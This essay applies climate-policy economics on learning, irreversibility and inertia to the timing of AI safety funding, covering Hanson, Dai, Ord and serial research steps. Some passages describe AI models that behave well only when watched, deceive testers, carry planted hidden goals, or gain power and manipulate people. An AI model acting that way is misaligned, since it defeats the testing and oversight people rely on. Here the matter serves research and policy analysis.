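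Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the known conditions under which the prospect of learning always calls for more caution. They therefore compared cases numerically. For most of the values they tried, the best current cut in emissions was smaller if people expected better information about the damage than if they never expected to learn anything. The best cut without learning may itself be large. *Times Higher Education* nevertheless reported the study as a finding that cutting emissions would be economically damaging.

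Emissions can be permanent without justifying extra caution. Suppose the best total for emissions over two periods is 100 units if the damage turns out to be low and 60 if it turns out to be high, and people learn which is true between the periods. If they emit 50 units in the first period, they can emit another 50 if the damage is low or another 10 if it is high. They reach the best total in both cases, so it does not matter that the first 50 units are permanent. If they emit 70 units in the first period and the damage is high, they would have to remove 10 units from the air to reach the best total. If they can't, they will wish they had emitted less.

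Bretteville and Aaheim (2003) argue in *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy* that the permanence of emissions adds value to early cuts only if people might later want to take back past emissions and be unable to. They report that this never happens in Kolstad's calculations. Kolstad assumed that equipment for cutting emissions lasts forever, so anyone who bought too much was stuck with the excess. Bretteville and Aaheim cite other economists who found that his conclusion reverses if the equipment wears out even slowly.

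Inertia makes the limit easier to reach. Suppose existing factories and power stations will emit at least 30 units in the second period, whatever people decide. Anyone who emits more than 30 units in the first period will then exceed the total of 60 after bad news. This helps explain why economists who modelled slow change favoured earlier cuts than Kolstad did. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher also concluded in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* that the prospect of learning favours flexible choices in more cases than economists had recognised.

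Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, estimated how much that flexibility is worth. In his model, a planner first chooses between early cuts and the deferred path, and in 2020 chooses between ceilings of 450 and 550 ppm. There is a 10 percent chance that climate damage is 7.8 times as high as in the ordinary case. If the planner ignores the prospect of learning, early cuts cost 0.51 percent of 1990 world output more than deferral. If the planner allows for it, they still cost 0.26 percent more. The difference, 0.25 percent of world output or about $50 billion, is the quasi-option value of early cuts.

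Ha-Duong repeated the calculation with nine other sets of assumptions. Across the ten cases, the quasi-option value of early cuts was positive in the six where deferral was cheaper and negative in the four where early cuts were cheaper. The prospect of learning always narrowed the cost gap between the two choices, because a planner who can change course later loses less by choosing badly now, but it never changed which was cheaper. Greater inertia raised the quasi-option value of early cuts, from −0.30 percent of world output with D at 20 years to +0.63 percent with D at 200 years. But it also made early cuts more expensive compared with deferral. Even for a planner who allowed for learning, early cuts were cheaper than deferral at 20 years and more expensive at 200.

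### The debate after 2000

In 2003, Bretteville and Aaheim judged that the small literature on learning and irreversibility leaned towards waiting. Governments later adopted a strict target in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims to hold warming well below 2°C. Ha-Duong and colleagues had noted that 450 to 500 ppm of carbon dioxide, together with other greenhouse gases, has about the same effect as doubling the pre-industrial concentration. Pindyck puts the most likely warming from a doubling at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Paris goal therefore probably requires a ceiling near or below the lowest one in the 1997 model, where delay is most expensive.

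Emissions in 2018 were about 36 billion tons of carbon dioxide, or 9.8 billion tons of carbon. In the 1997 calculations, the cheapest paths to a known ceiling of 450 ppm peak in 2015 at no more than 9.2 billion tons of carbon. If the ceiling is unknown until 2020, the best level for that year is between 9.6 and 10.1 billion tons. Actual emissions were therefore too high for a planner who knew the ceiling was 450 ppm, but about right for one who didn't yet know the ceiling. This doesn't show that governments followed such a plan, since emissions also depend on economic growth and fuel prices.

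Nobody can observe what the delay cost, because there is no world that started cutting emissions in 1997 to compare with ours. In the model, waiting until 2020 raises the cost by 25 to 72 percent if the ceiling is 450 ppm. The actual increase was probably smaller, since some countries subsidised clean energy in the meantime. The estimate also leaves out damage from the additional warming. When Ha-Duong and colleagues included damage and let the model calculate the ceiling, waiting until 2020 raised the combined cost by between 2 and 15 percent.

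In *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, Gerlagh and Liski (2018) consider a world in which people can learn the true cost of warming only after a good deal of it has happened. They find that until then, the price on carbon emissions should rise faster than the economy grows. A lack of visible damage in that early period is therefore a poor reason to relax climate policy.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

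Inertia affects some kinds of safety work more than others. In *Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints*, Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong found that the best emissions cuts differ between sectors of the economy, largely because of differences in inertia, especially after a 20-year delay. In AI safety, training specialists and passing laws are slow, while a company can stop a training run in a day. The argument from inertia therefore supports an early start on research, training and institutions more than it supports early restraint. Restraint could also become slow if customers and investors come to depend on uninterrupted progress, as Grubb's coal mines, railways and power stations depend on one another.

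Safety methods probably also improve through use. A laboratory that has to test every model before releasing it has a reason to make testing cheaper and faster, much as California's subsidies gave turbine makers a reason to improve their turbines. But the cost of electricity is easy to measure, while it may be hard to tell whether a safety method works or only appears to, so demand for safety methods could make tests cheaper without making them better.

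Nobody knows how much AI safety work will be enough, just as nobody knew which ceiling on atmospheric concentrations would be needed. If preparing too little would do much more harm than preparing too much, preparing only for the average case is a mistake. The climate modellers could calculate the size of that mistake because all their ceilings were in parts per million. AI safety has no such unit, so the comparison supports preparing for more than the average case but can't be used to calculate how much more.

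The case for deferring emission cuts also relies on a budget. A ton not emitted in 2030 roughly makes up for a ton emitted in 2000, so the world can choose the cheapest time to cut. Safety research may work similarly if a certain amount has to be finished by a certain date. But the danger from operating AI models doesn't work this way, because extra care in 2030 can't make up for a catastrophe that a model causes in 2027. AI also has no equivalent of the oceans, which slowly absorb early emissions. The argument from capital turnover is weaker for AI too, because developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace power stations, so waiting for the next replacement takes little time.

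Most climate damage grows gradually, and the results of Kolstad and of Ulph and Ulph depend on the assumption that people who have emitted too much can usually correct the mistake in the next period. That assumption may be reasonable for AI harms that society can notice and reverse, such as many kinds of fraud, but it fails for a permanent loss of human control, after which people could no longer correct their mistakes. The results are therefore no reason to delay precautions against such a loss.

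Climate researchers could also check their models against decades of measurements of emissions, carbon dioxide and temperature, and they had time to revise their advice. In the version of the model with high inertia and a 3 percent discount rate, the path to 450 ppm levels off in 2060, and the delay from 1997 to 2020 was a little over a third of the time until then. A third of the 18-month takeoff in Gan's scenario is six months. People who spent those months watching for danger would see his measure of AI capability rise only from 0 to about 0.1, a tenth of the total change.

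## Where information comes from during the wait

The rule for choosing between acting now and waiting assumes that a funder who waits will learn whether the danger is real. That knowledge could come with time alone, if events reveal the truth whatever people do. It could also come from use, since some harms appear only once many people use a system, or from deliberate research. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt, largely because information comes with time in one and from use in the other.

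### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. A disaster would harm the industries that use the new technology, and some of them would be unable to switch back.

Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and let λ be the rate at which it arrives if one is coming. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is down to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent.

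An industry should switch when the gain outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. In the example, half of the industries using the technology would be stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, the formula implies that no industry should switch for about 18 years. Adoption should then accelerate, with half of industries switching by about year 35 and the rest within about eight more years.

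A better technology can justify a longer wait. If the technology raises growth to 3.8 percent, the first industries should switch to it after about 9 years, but the last should wait almost 60. Mistakes do more damage when the technology is more capable, and a short delay gives up little compared with the huge benefits that come later.

These results depend on the assumption that people learn equally fast whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mostly for simplicity, and they defend it by noting that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is used everywhere. They accept that early adoption might speed up learning and might also increase the risk.

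### Learning by use

Joshua Gans (not Li Gan, who built the takeoff model) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, a regulator decides how much AI use to allow in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of full use that the regulator allows. At 40 percent of full use, people have a 40 percent chance of discovering a real harm, and if nobody uses AI, they have no chance.

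Suppose full use of AI brings benefits of 100 per period, and there is a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 350 per period. The expected damage is 105, which is more than the benefits, so a regulator who could never learn more would ban AI.

Now suppose that the regulator can learn from use and stop it later. Allowing full use at once loses 5 on average in the first period, but it shows whether AI is harmful. If AI is harmless, which has a 70 percent chance, the second period brings 100. If it is harmful, the regulator stops its use. The expected value of this plan is 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65. Banning AI for the first period is worth nothing, because the regulator learns nothing and has the same reason to ban it in the second.

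If time alone reveals the truth by the end of the first period, immediate full use is still worth 65. But waiting is now worth 70, because the regulator avoids the expected loss of 5 and learns just as much. The better choice changes from immediate use to delay only because the source of the learning has changed.

| What reveals the harm | Best plan if use can stop later | Best plan if it can't |
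|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ban AI (0) | Ban AI (0) |
| Time alone | Wait one period (70) | Wait one period (70) |
| Use alone | Allow full use now (65) | Allow about half of full use now (11) |

When use can't be reversed, allowing full use at once loses 10 on average over the two periods. Allowing half of it limits the loss and still gives an even chance of discovering a real harm, so a mildly pessimistic regulator may still allow some use in order to learn. An optimistic regulator who puts the chance of harm at only 20 percent would allow full use even without any prospect of learning. If she can learn from use but can't reverse it, irreversibility makes her more cautious, and her best first step is to allow 80 percent of full use.

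Gans uses "lab learning" to mean anything people can find out without putting AI on the market. It works well for medicines and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions use it. The case for learning by use is fairly strong for harms like that, which society can notice and correct, but it fails for a permanent loss of human control.

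*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), a newspaper article, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Gans's own model implies that a trial at 5 percent of full use would miss a real harm 95 percent of the time, and that 20 independent trials would all miss it 36 percent of the time. Small trials are a good substitute for wide use only if researchers watch them far more closely than anyone watches ordinary customers.

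### When the company knows more than the regulator

In both models the regulator knows how learning works. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a company develops a technology in irreversible steps. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and accepts more risk, perhaps because other people would suffer most of the damage. The regulator doesn't know what else the company may learn or exactly how much risk it will take, so she looks for the rule with the best worst-case outcome.

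The rule they derive is a cap on how far the technology may advance. The company pays no extra tax and makes its own decisions below the cap, but the regulator forbids development beyond it. She sets the cap where she would stop if she controlled the technology, and she raises or lowers it as her information changes. The company may reach the cap as quickly as it likes.

The company accepts more risk than the regulator does. If it stops below the cap, she has no reason to push it further, because she would want to stop too if she knew what it knows. If it wants to go beyond the cap, she can't tell whether it has strong evidence of safety or just enough to satisfy its own higher tolerance for risk.

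Koh and Sanguanmoo call the dangerous case "weak optimism". Each step without a disaster makes the company a little more confident, so it takes the next one, even though the regulator would stop if she held the same belief. Without a cap, the outcome can be worse than if the company had learned nothing. They apply this to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's argument that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. In their view, the possibility of learning should not reassure anyone unless regulation is strict.

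The cap also holds back a company with good evidence of safety that the regulator can't verify. It requires a measure of how advanced an AI system is. Training compute and scores on capability tests are possible measures, but a developer can improve a model without using more training compute, and tests can miss abilities.

### Changing course to learn

Governments can choose a policy partly for what they would learn from it. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (van Wijnbergen and Willems, 2012) uses this idea to argue that even climate sceptics, meaning people who are unsure whether humans cause global warming, should want lower emissions.

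Suppose the world warms by 0.2°C per decade. One hypothesis attributes this to emissions, and the other to a natural trend. If emissions stay the same, both predict another 0.2°C, so another decade of data can't show which is right. If the world halves its emissions, the first hypothesis predicts 0.1°C and the second still predicts 0.2°C. In the paper's model, the chance of learning the truth is the gap between the two predictions divided by the width of the random variation. If random variation can add or subtract up to 0.1°C, its width is 0.2°C, and halving emissions gives a 50 percent chance of settling the question within a decade.

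Raising emissions by half would be just as informative. But nobody could take the extra emissions back if they proved harmful, so a sceptic should experiment "in the safe direction". The response to acid rain is a precedent. In the 1960s, people argued over whether pollution was making Norwegian lakes acidic. Governments cut sulphur emissions before the argument was over, the acidity fell some years later, and little doubt remained about the cause.

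The model gives only the direction of the change. It doesn't determine how large the cut should be, or whether a sceptic should cut more or less than someone already convinced.

AI developers can create similar contrasts through research. In an *evaluation*, testers give a model tasks under controlled conditions to see what it can do and how it behaves. A model that shares its developers' aims may behave the same under observation as one that doesn't but expects to be watched. Testers then learn little from more observation of the same kind, just as they would from another decade of constant emissions. They learn more if they can make the model believe that nobody is watching, although a capable model may recognise the test.

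Researchers can also train a model to have a known fault, such as a hidden goal, and ask a second team to find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can count how often a detection method misses it. The experiment carries little risk if the model is small and isolated. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

A *limited release*, in which a developer first gives a model to a small number of users, is closer to Gans's learning by use. The developer can withdraw the model if problems appear, unless it has published the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose such a policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial, and after a trial decides whether to release or withdraw the system. In their model, this policy achieves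 the best outcome for society, while a tax on expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

Research happens only if somebody pays for it. A funder who defers everything, including research on whether a danger is real, has to rely on events and other people's work for information. When Ord advised leaving most direct work until later, he made an exception for research on whether a risk is credible, and this argument supports that exception.

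### Slow learning

Evidence may accumulate too slowly to be useful. In 1999, Kolstad and fellow economist David Kelly studied how a planner could learn about the climate from each new temperature reading. Learning is slow because random weather hides much of the signal. Van Wijnbergen and Willems note that, by Kelly and Kolstad's argument, higher emissions would speed up learning, but raising emissions for that purpose would add to the danger. If two numbers in the temperature equation are unknown instead of one, learning may take thousands of years.

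Some questions take much less evidence to answer than others. Van Wijnbergen and Willems ask only whether emissions matter at all, so they expect the first visible response about ten years after emissions change. Measuring how strongly the climate responds takes far longer. Similarly, one experiment may show that a model can deceive its testers, but estimating how often it would deceive people in ordinary use takes a great many experiments.

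Waiting provides especially little information about rare events. If the disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's example took 100 years to arrive on average instead of 20, 20 years without a disaster would lower its probability only from 20 to 17 percent. Slow learning weakens the case for deferral, because a funder who waits loses time and learns little.

### Growing confidence in a wrong answer

New information can also lead people away from the truth, which climate researchers call *negative learning*. It happened with the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage it. As they measured the relevant chemical reactions more precisely, their models showed a smaller effect. By 1984, they expected a long-run loss of only 2 to 4 percent if emissions stayed at their 1980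 level. Many governments saw this as support for waiting.

Scientists then discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in data running up to 1985, according to Physics Today. Their models had left out reactions on particle surfaces because chemists had assumed these were too slow to matter. Better measurements of the other reactions had made the forecasts look more reliable without correcting that mistake.

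Climate researchers have simulated the same problem. The simulated scientists revise their estimates correctly as each decade's data arrive, but their model lacks one process that adds to warming. They explain the extra warming by raising their estimate of another quantity, and grow more certain of the wrong number. Their forecasts for a century ahead are worse in 2080 than in 2000. As a result, emissions cuts are too small, at an average cost of $1.1 trillion. When the missing process cools the planet instead, the cuts are too large, but the average cost is only about $10 billion.

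The same could happen to an AI laboratory that keeps improving its tests for familiar failures. Its models would pass more of them and its staff would become more confident, even if no test covered the most dangerous failure. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the gap, but outsiders with different assumptions might, especially if they plant faults for the laboratory to find.

### Why a clean record may not carry over

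Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3 percent, it would have only a 5 percent chance of doing so. Testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower, but only for that model and that kind of task.

Acemoglu and Lensman treat the new technology as a single thing that is either dangerous or not, even though its capability grows every year. In their model, years without harm from early versions therefore make people more confident that later versions are safe. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) instead models two technologies whose dangers are independent, and assumes that people learn only about the one they use. If everyone uses the first without harm, the probability that it is harmful falls to zero, but the probability for the second does not change.

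A stronger AI model probably falls between these two cases. In the earlier example, 20 quiet years reduce the probability of disaster from 20 to 8 percent. If a new model's safety depends on exactly the same unknown facts, its probability of disaster is also 8 percent. If it depends on entirely separate facts with the same starting odds, the probability is still 20 percent. If the two cases are equally likely, the probability is about 14 percent.

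Safe operation is mainly evidence about the state hazard of an existing model, and much weaker evidence about the step hazard of moving to a stronger one. A model that would misuse access to a company's servers, but lacks the skill to do so, has the same safety record as a harmless model. The difference may appear only in a successor that has the skill. Testing that successor in isolation, before anyone relies on it, could therefore teach developers more about its safety than years of safe use of the earlier model.

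## Research that cannot be hurried later

A funder who waits for better evidence still needs time to act on it. A short time may be enough if money can speed up the work, but work that can't be hurried has to start before the evidence arrives. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for more than a decade that most of the work can wait. His critics think much of the research will take years, however much funders spend.

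### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson explained his view at length in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) and restated it in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expects AI to develop much as energy and transport did, with many suppliers selling similar systems at similar prices, the systems improving gradually, and people dealing with most problems as they appear.

Competition would limit the harm. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But owners and governments already face this danger from human managers and generals, and Hanson thinks the usual protections against coups mostly work. He would rely on liability insurance for accidents that hurt bystanders.

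Hanson also thinks people can do little about a system before they know its details. Engineers designing a nuclear plant ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, and most of the failures they imagine never occur. They can do this only because they have a design to examine. Hanson compares early AI safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to prevent nuclear war or write rules on police invasions of privacy. He thinks building a research field makes sense only when the time it takes to build is roughly the time until people need it.

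Meanwhile, the money can grow, but only modestly over a few years. The argument therefore relies more on a claim Hanson made in a 2019 exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment. He wrote that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it and much less on how long they take. If so, spending $50 million a year for two years achieves about as much as $10 million a year for ten, and the funder who waits knows better what to spend it on.

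Waiting is safe only if some warning comes first, and Hanson expects one because innovation usually proceeds in small steps. In his example, AI is 200 years away on average. If it could arrive in a single leap at any time, the chance would be about 1 in 200 every year, and he accepts that people would have to start work at once. This resembles AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "foom" scenario, in which one system suddenly becomes powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else. If AI instead requires thousands of small advances, people can see roughly how far they have come, and the true date may be only 10 percent earlier or later than expected. As evidence of gradual innovation, Hanson points out that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and that the most-cited academic papers receive only a small share of all citations.

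In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson adds that powerful AI may consist of many narrow services from separate firms, none of them broad enough to take over the world. He quotes a critic, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who expected a single general system to do better at most tasks once someone could build one. The general-purpose models of 2026 fit Shah's forecast better, although several companies compete to sell them, as Hanson expected.

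Hanson told Dai that waiting makes sense even if AI changes fast, as long as the warning comes early enough and people can move resources to the problem quickly enough. He and his critics differ mainly on this point.

He also thinks a few people should always follow the problem closely enough to tell the rest when to act. In the AI Impacts interview, he suggested that 10 to 100 people might be enough, and that it might be time to set up a system for tracking progress. He worries that louder warnings would do harm. Enthusiasts have announced the age of space colonisation for 50 years, so the public may not believe them when it comes, and he thinks the same could happen with AI risk.

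### Why money may not replace time

Dai had listed four reasons to hurry in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019), and he and other commenters added more in the discussion with Hanson. One of these reasons was that talent can't be saved the way money can. If an alignment researcher stops working today, that doesn't produce two researchers in ten years. A funder can invest money for later, but once the danger is obvious, there will be plenty of money from others, and qualified people will still be scarce. Hanson replied that there is nothing to debate unless some resource can be moved, whether it is called money or talent. Dai answered that people could still move it to another good cause today.

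A slow takeoff weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Universities have time to train new researchers if the first clear warning comes ten years before the danger, but not if it comes two years before. Either way, the objection is a reason to spend some money on training early, because trained people are harder to obtain at short notice than money.

Other commenters doubted that more people would mean faster research. One compared alignment to the discovery of general relativity, arguing that 50 mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that 50 Einsteins would not have been 50 times as fast. Another guessed that the output of a software project grows with the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, a project that takes 10 programmers six years would take 100 programmers three years and 1,000 programmers two years. The labour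 would rise from 60 person-years to 300, and then to 2,000. Spending more could still speed up the work, but the extra cost would soon use up any return on savings.

Another comment argued that some research can be hurried. If a problem needs a single breakthrough that a small team could make, as with public-key encryption, separate teams can all try at once. If each of ten teams has an independent 10 percent chance of success in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. Money therefore helps much more with such a problem than with one that needs ten ideas, each building on the last.

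Dai thought alignment might need a long chain of ideas. He thought the safest approaches depended on solving hard philosophical problems, which could take a century, so it would be hopeless to start only after a clear ten-year warning. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected more from work on the actual systems once they existed. If Dai is right about how long the work would take, even a ten-year takeoff would be too short to complete it.

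The dispute goes back at least to Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* ("FAI" is friendly AI, roughly what people now call aligned AI). Yudkowsky suspected that building unsafe AI takes fewer sequential steps than building safe AI, and that the work is easier to divide among many researchers. In a comment, Dai gave an example with invented numbers, in which unsafe AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while safe AI needs 2,000 and gets 1. Without economic growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, unsafe AI arrives in about 35.

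Safety researchers complete 100 units of work before the deadline whether they have 35 years or 100. If only total resources matter, they are equally well prepared either way. If the work has to proceed in sequence, they are much worse off with 35 years. Dai's own concern was that the world would also have less time to change course. Paul Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's position relied on many claims that were unlikely to all be true. One was that the outcome depends mainly on having the right theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.

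### Why gradual progress may not be safe

Three of Dai's four reasons don't require a sudden leap. Making an AI share human values is likely to make it more expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level systems lack those values, safer ones may never catch up. AI systems may also take over more and more of the economy at a pace that is slow for them but fast for us, leaving people little time to solve the problem. Finally, the law may stop protecting human property once AI systems are far more capable than people.

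One commenter answered that developers will work on control anyway, since an AI that nobody can control is useless, but accepted that giving an AI human values is a different and probably much harder problem. Customers would notice a system that ignores instructions but might miss one that follows them while its goals slowly diverge from theirs.

The worry about entrenchment also applies to a slow takeoff and may even be stronger there, because companies would have years to build their business around systems that are useful but not aligned. The recoverable share, r, would then fall every year, even though no catastrophe had happened and nothing looked urgent. Dai's remaining reason depends more on speed. He feared that superintelligent AI might soon follow human-level AI and manipulate what people believe and value. If decades separate the two, people have more time to develop defences.

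Dai also suggested that the warning signs might already have passed. Hanson disagreed in 2019, writing that human-level AI wasn't remotely close, and in the interview he put it at least a century away. Dai cited Christiano's estimate of a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and 35 percent within 20. Hanson called these numbers "crazy extreme" and offered to bet against them. He also warned that people in most research areas call for more money for their own area. Dai replied that Christiano was spending his own money on other people's alignment research, but admitted that he knew of no really good argument that human-level AI was coming soon.

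Dai's suggestion is much stronger now than it was in 2019. AI already speeds up its own development. In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. Hanson's own tests therefore support more safety work than he recommended. Researchers now have detailed systems to study, and the time needed to build a research field is no longer short compared with the time until people may need it. These developments don't refute his view that competition and liability would keep the harm manageable. Nobody has been able to test that view on systems more capable than people.

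### Ord's five effects

Toby Ord's 2014 essay offers a way to weigh these arguments. It describes five effects that change the value of an hour of work depending on when someone does it. Only one of them, nearsightedness, favours late work.

Course setting is better done early, because an effort heading in the wrong direction wastes more the longer it continues. Ord imagines a movement that trains specialists for one danger when it should be training people who can work on several. If the movement changes its plan in the tenth year instead of the first, it may have to retrain hundreds of people rather than a few.

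Self-improvement covers lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as a university degree, better management or political influence. Someone who takes a degree at the start of a career can use it for 40 years. An organisation can also improve itself by becoming less likely to collapse.

Growth is effort that produces more effort later. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later, because new members recruit others. A movement that grows by 20 percent a year is about six times as large after a decade, but growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined.

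Serial depth is the number of steps that people must complete one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may be similar. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. He thought it would be a mistake to save all the research for the last possible year, but the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

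Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later. He also found it quite plausible that early work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. If both guesses use later research as the benchmark, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth at least a hundred hours of direct research that year. These guesses are rough, but the gap is large enough that the order of the work could matter more than modest differences in its quality.

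This is why he advised people to spend the next decade mainly on building capacity and to do most direct research afterwards. He made exceptions for research on whether a risk is credible, and for research that attracts academics to the field or helps a young movement raise money.

A commenter on Ord's post wanted more direct work from the start. The commenter argued that a movement needs something to form around, and that if it only talks about research, it will attract people who like talking about research. Researchers also learn things from a real project that planning would not teach them. And a group that saves its effort for later may break up before using any of it.

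### Six steps that take three years

Suppose researchers develop a safety method in six stages, each of which depends on the results of the one before. Each stage requires five person-years of work and lasts at least six months, because the researchers have to train a model and study how it behaves. Developing the method therefore takes at least three years, however many researchers work on it.

A team of 5 needs a year for each stage and finishes in six years. A team of 10 finishes in three years, and a team of 1,000 also needs three years, since no stage can last less than six months. Hanson's claim about total resources is true for the first doubling of the team and false after that. The latest safe start is therefore

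arrival date of the danger − 3 years − a margin for error

The margin can matter as much as the three years. Research often fails, so suppose each stage has a 20 percent chance of failing and needing another six months. The chance that all six stages succeed the first time is then only 26 percent. The table shows how the odds improve with an earlier start if the danger arrives in January 2032. In the last column, two teams work separately on each stage, and the project moves on if either succeeds.

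| Margin | Latest start | Chance of finishing in time, one team | Chance of finishing in time, two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2029 | 26% | 78% |
| One year | January 2028 | 80% | Over 99% |
| Two years | January 2027 | 97% | Over 99% |

A second team improves the odds about as much as an extra year does. A funder can therefore start later if it pays for duplicate work, but no later than January 2029, however many teams it funds. The second team helps less if both teams share the same assumptions, because they may fail for the same reason.

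The funder can start on time without committing to the whole project. The first stage takes 5 of the 30 person-years, and the funder can stop after any stage if the danger turns out to be small. So serial depth is a strong reason to begin early but a much weaker reason to spend most of the money early.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) explains why a larger workforce can't remove such steps. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them, test them and repeat the process several times. AI research has a similar limit. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but the calculations within each experiment still have to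 follow one another.

Better tools can shorten a stage of research or let people divide it up. Faster chips would shorten each experiment, and an accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes at once. A funder could so pay for better tools before it's clear which safety method will be needed. Trammell thinks a shortage of people and equipment has usually held research back more than the difficulty of dividing it up, which supports Hanson's view of most past research. He expects that difficulty to matter more once AI systems multiply the number of researchers, but notes that hardly anyone has measured it.

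No one has counted the stages in alignment research either. The six in the example are illustrative, and a different number would move the latest start date by years. Three stages would take at least 18 months, and Hanson's plan to wait for a clear warning would be fairly safe. Twenty would take at least ten years, and the work should already be well advanced.

### Ord's advice after twelve years

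Ord wrote in a July 2014 essay that most of the risk from AI was probably 25 to 35 years away. If AI that can replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, it will have come about 13 years after the essay. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord gave a later date. His median for AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of scientific progress was 2038, which is 24 years after the essay and close to the lower end of his old range. But he could not rule out such AI within nine months.

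Someone who spent the recommended decade building capacity would have turned to direct research in 2024. That leaves 14 years for research if arrival is in 2038, but only about three if it is in 2027. Three years is just enough for the six-stage project if nothing goes wrong.

Nearsightedness has proved a real problem. Many leading models now write out their reasoning in words people can read, which Ord, in the interview, called an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. Researchers in 2014 could not have planned to study or protect it. This shows how hard it was to choose the right subject, though their work was not necessarily wasted, since early projects may have trained people who later worked on these models.

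The evidence on growth is thinner. In January 2026, Toby Tremlett featured Ord's essay on the EA Forum and asked readers whether their community should have invested more in its own growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. One reader, Mjreard, thought the decade had been a marked success but that the community still lacked the talent and influence needed for big problems. He added that it had several times taken people and money away from projects that were helping it grow. Another, Ulf Graf, thought the community might have done well to copy the School for Moral Ambition, which persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre based her answer largely on her view that people who expect AI soon have more influence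 in the discussion than their arguments deserve.

These comments suggest that Ord was right to recommend growth and that the community may have done too little of it. They are weak evidence because they come from a few members of the movement that would have grown, so Hanson's warning about people who want more resources for their own field applies to them too. Nobody can observe how the decade would have gone with more recruiting and less research.

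The advice's main weakness was separating the two kinds of work so sharply in time. It assumed a single range of dates for AI's arrival, so it gave little protection if AI came sooner. It also treated early research mainly as a way to support growth, but serial depth, the need to do some steps in order, makes the first stages of a long project valuable in themselves. Ord mentioned this effect but did not think it needed many years.

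Ord's five effects are still useful, but they now lead to different advice. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait, because researchers can study the models that companies use. Growth has less time to produce results if AI arrives soon. A movement growing 20 percent a year would be a fifth larger by the end of 2027, and many of its new members would still be in training. By 2038 it could be about eight times as large. The choice between recruiting and direct research depends heavily on the arrival date, which nobody knows. In the interview, he recommended that governments prepare for AI to come early while also building the institutions, treaties and technical methods that may take many years.

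## Spreading effort over early and late arrival dates

A funder preparing for AI in 2027 needs work that people can finish within months, while one preparing for 2045 can begin by training researchers. Nobody knows which date is closer to the truth, so funders have to decide how much to spend on each.

Funders could divide their money among possible AI arrival dates in proportion to probability, giving a fifth of it to dates that have a 20 percent chance. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that early dates may deserve more than a proportional share. If AI comes soon, people will have done little safety work by then, so each extra hour of work adds more than it would if AI came later, after more work had been done.

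Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, counted human-level AI as arriving "soon" if it came within 20 years of 2015 and "later" if it took 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone at the time thought the later period was much more likely.

### Diminishing returns

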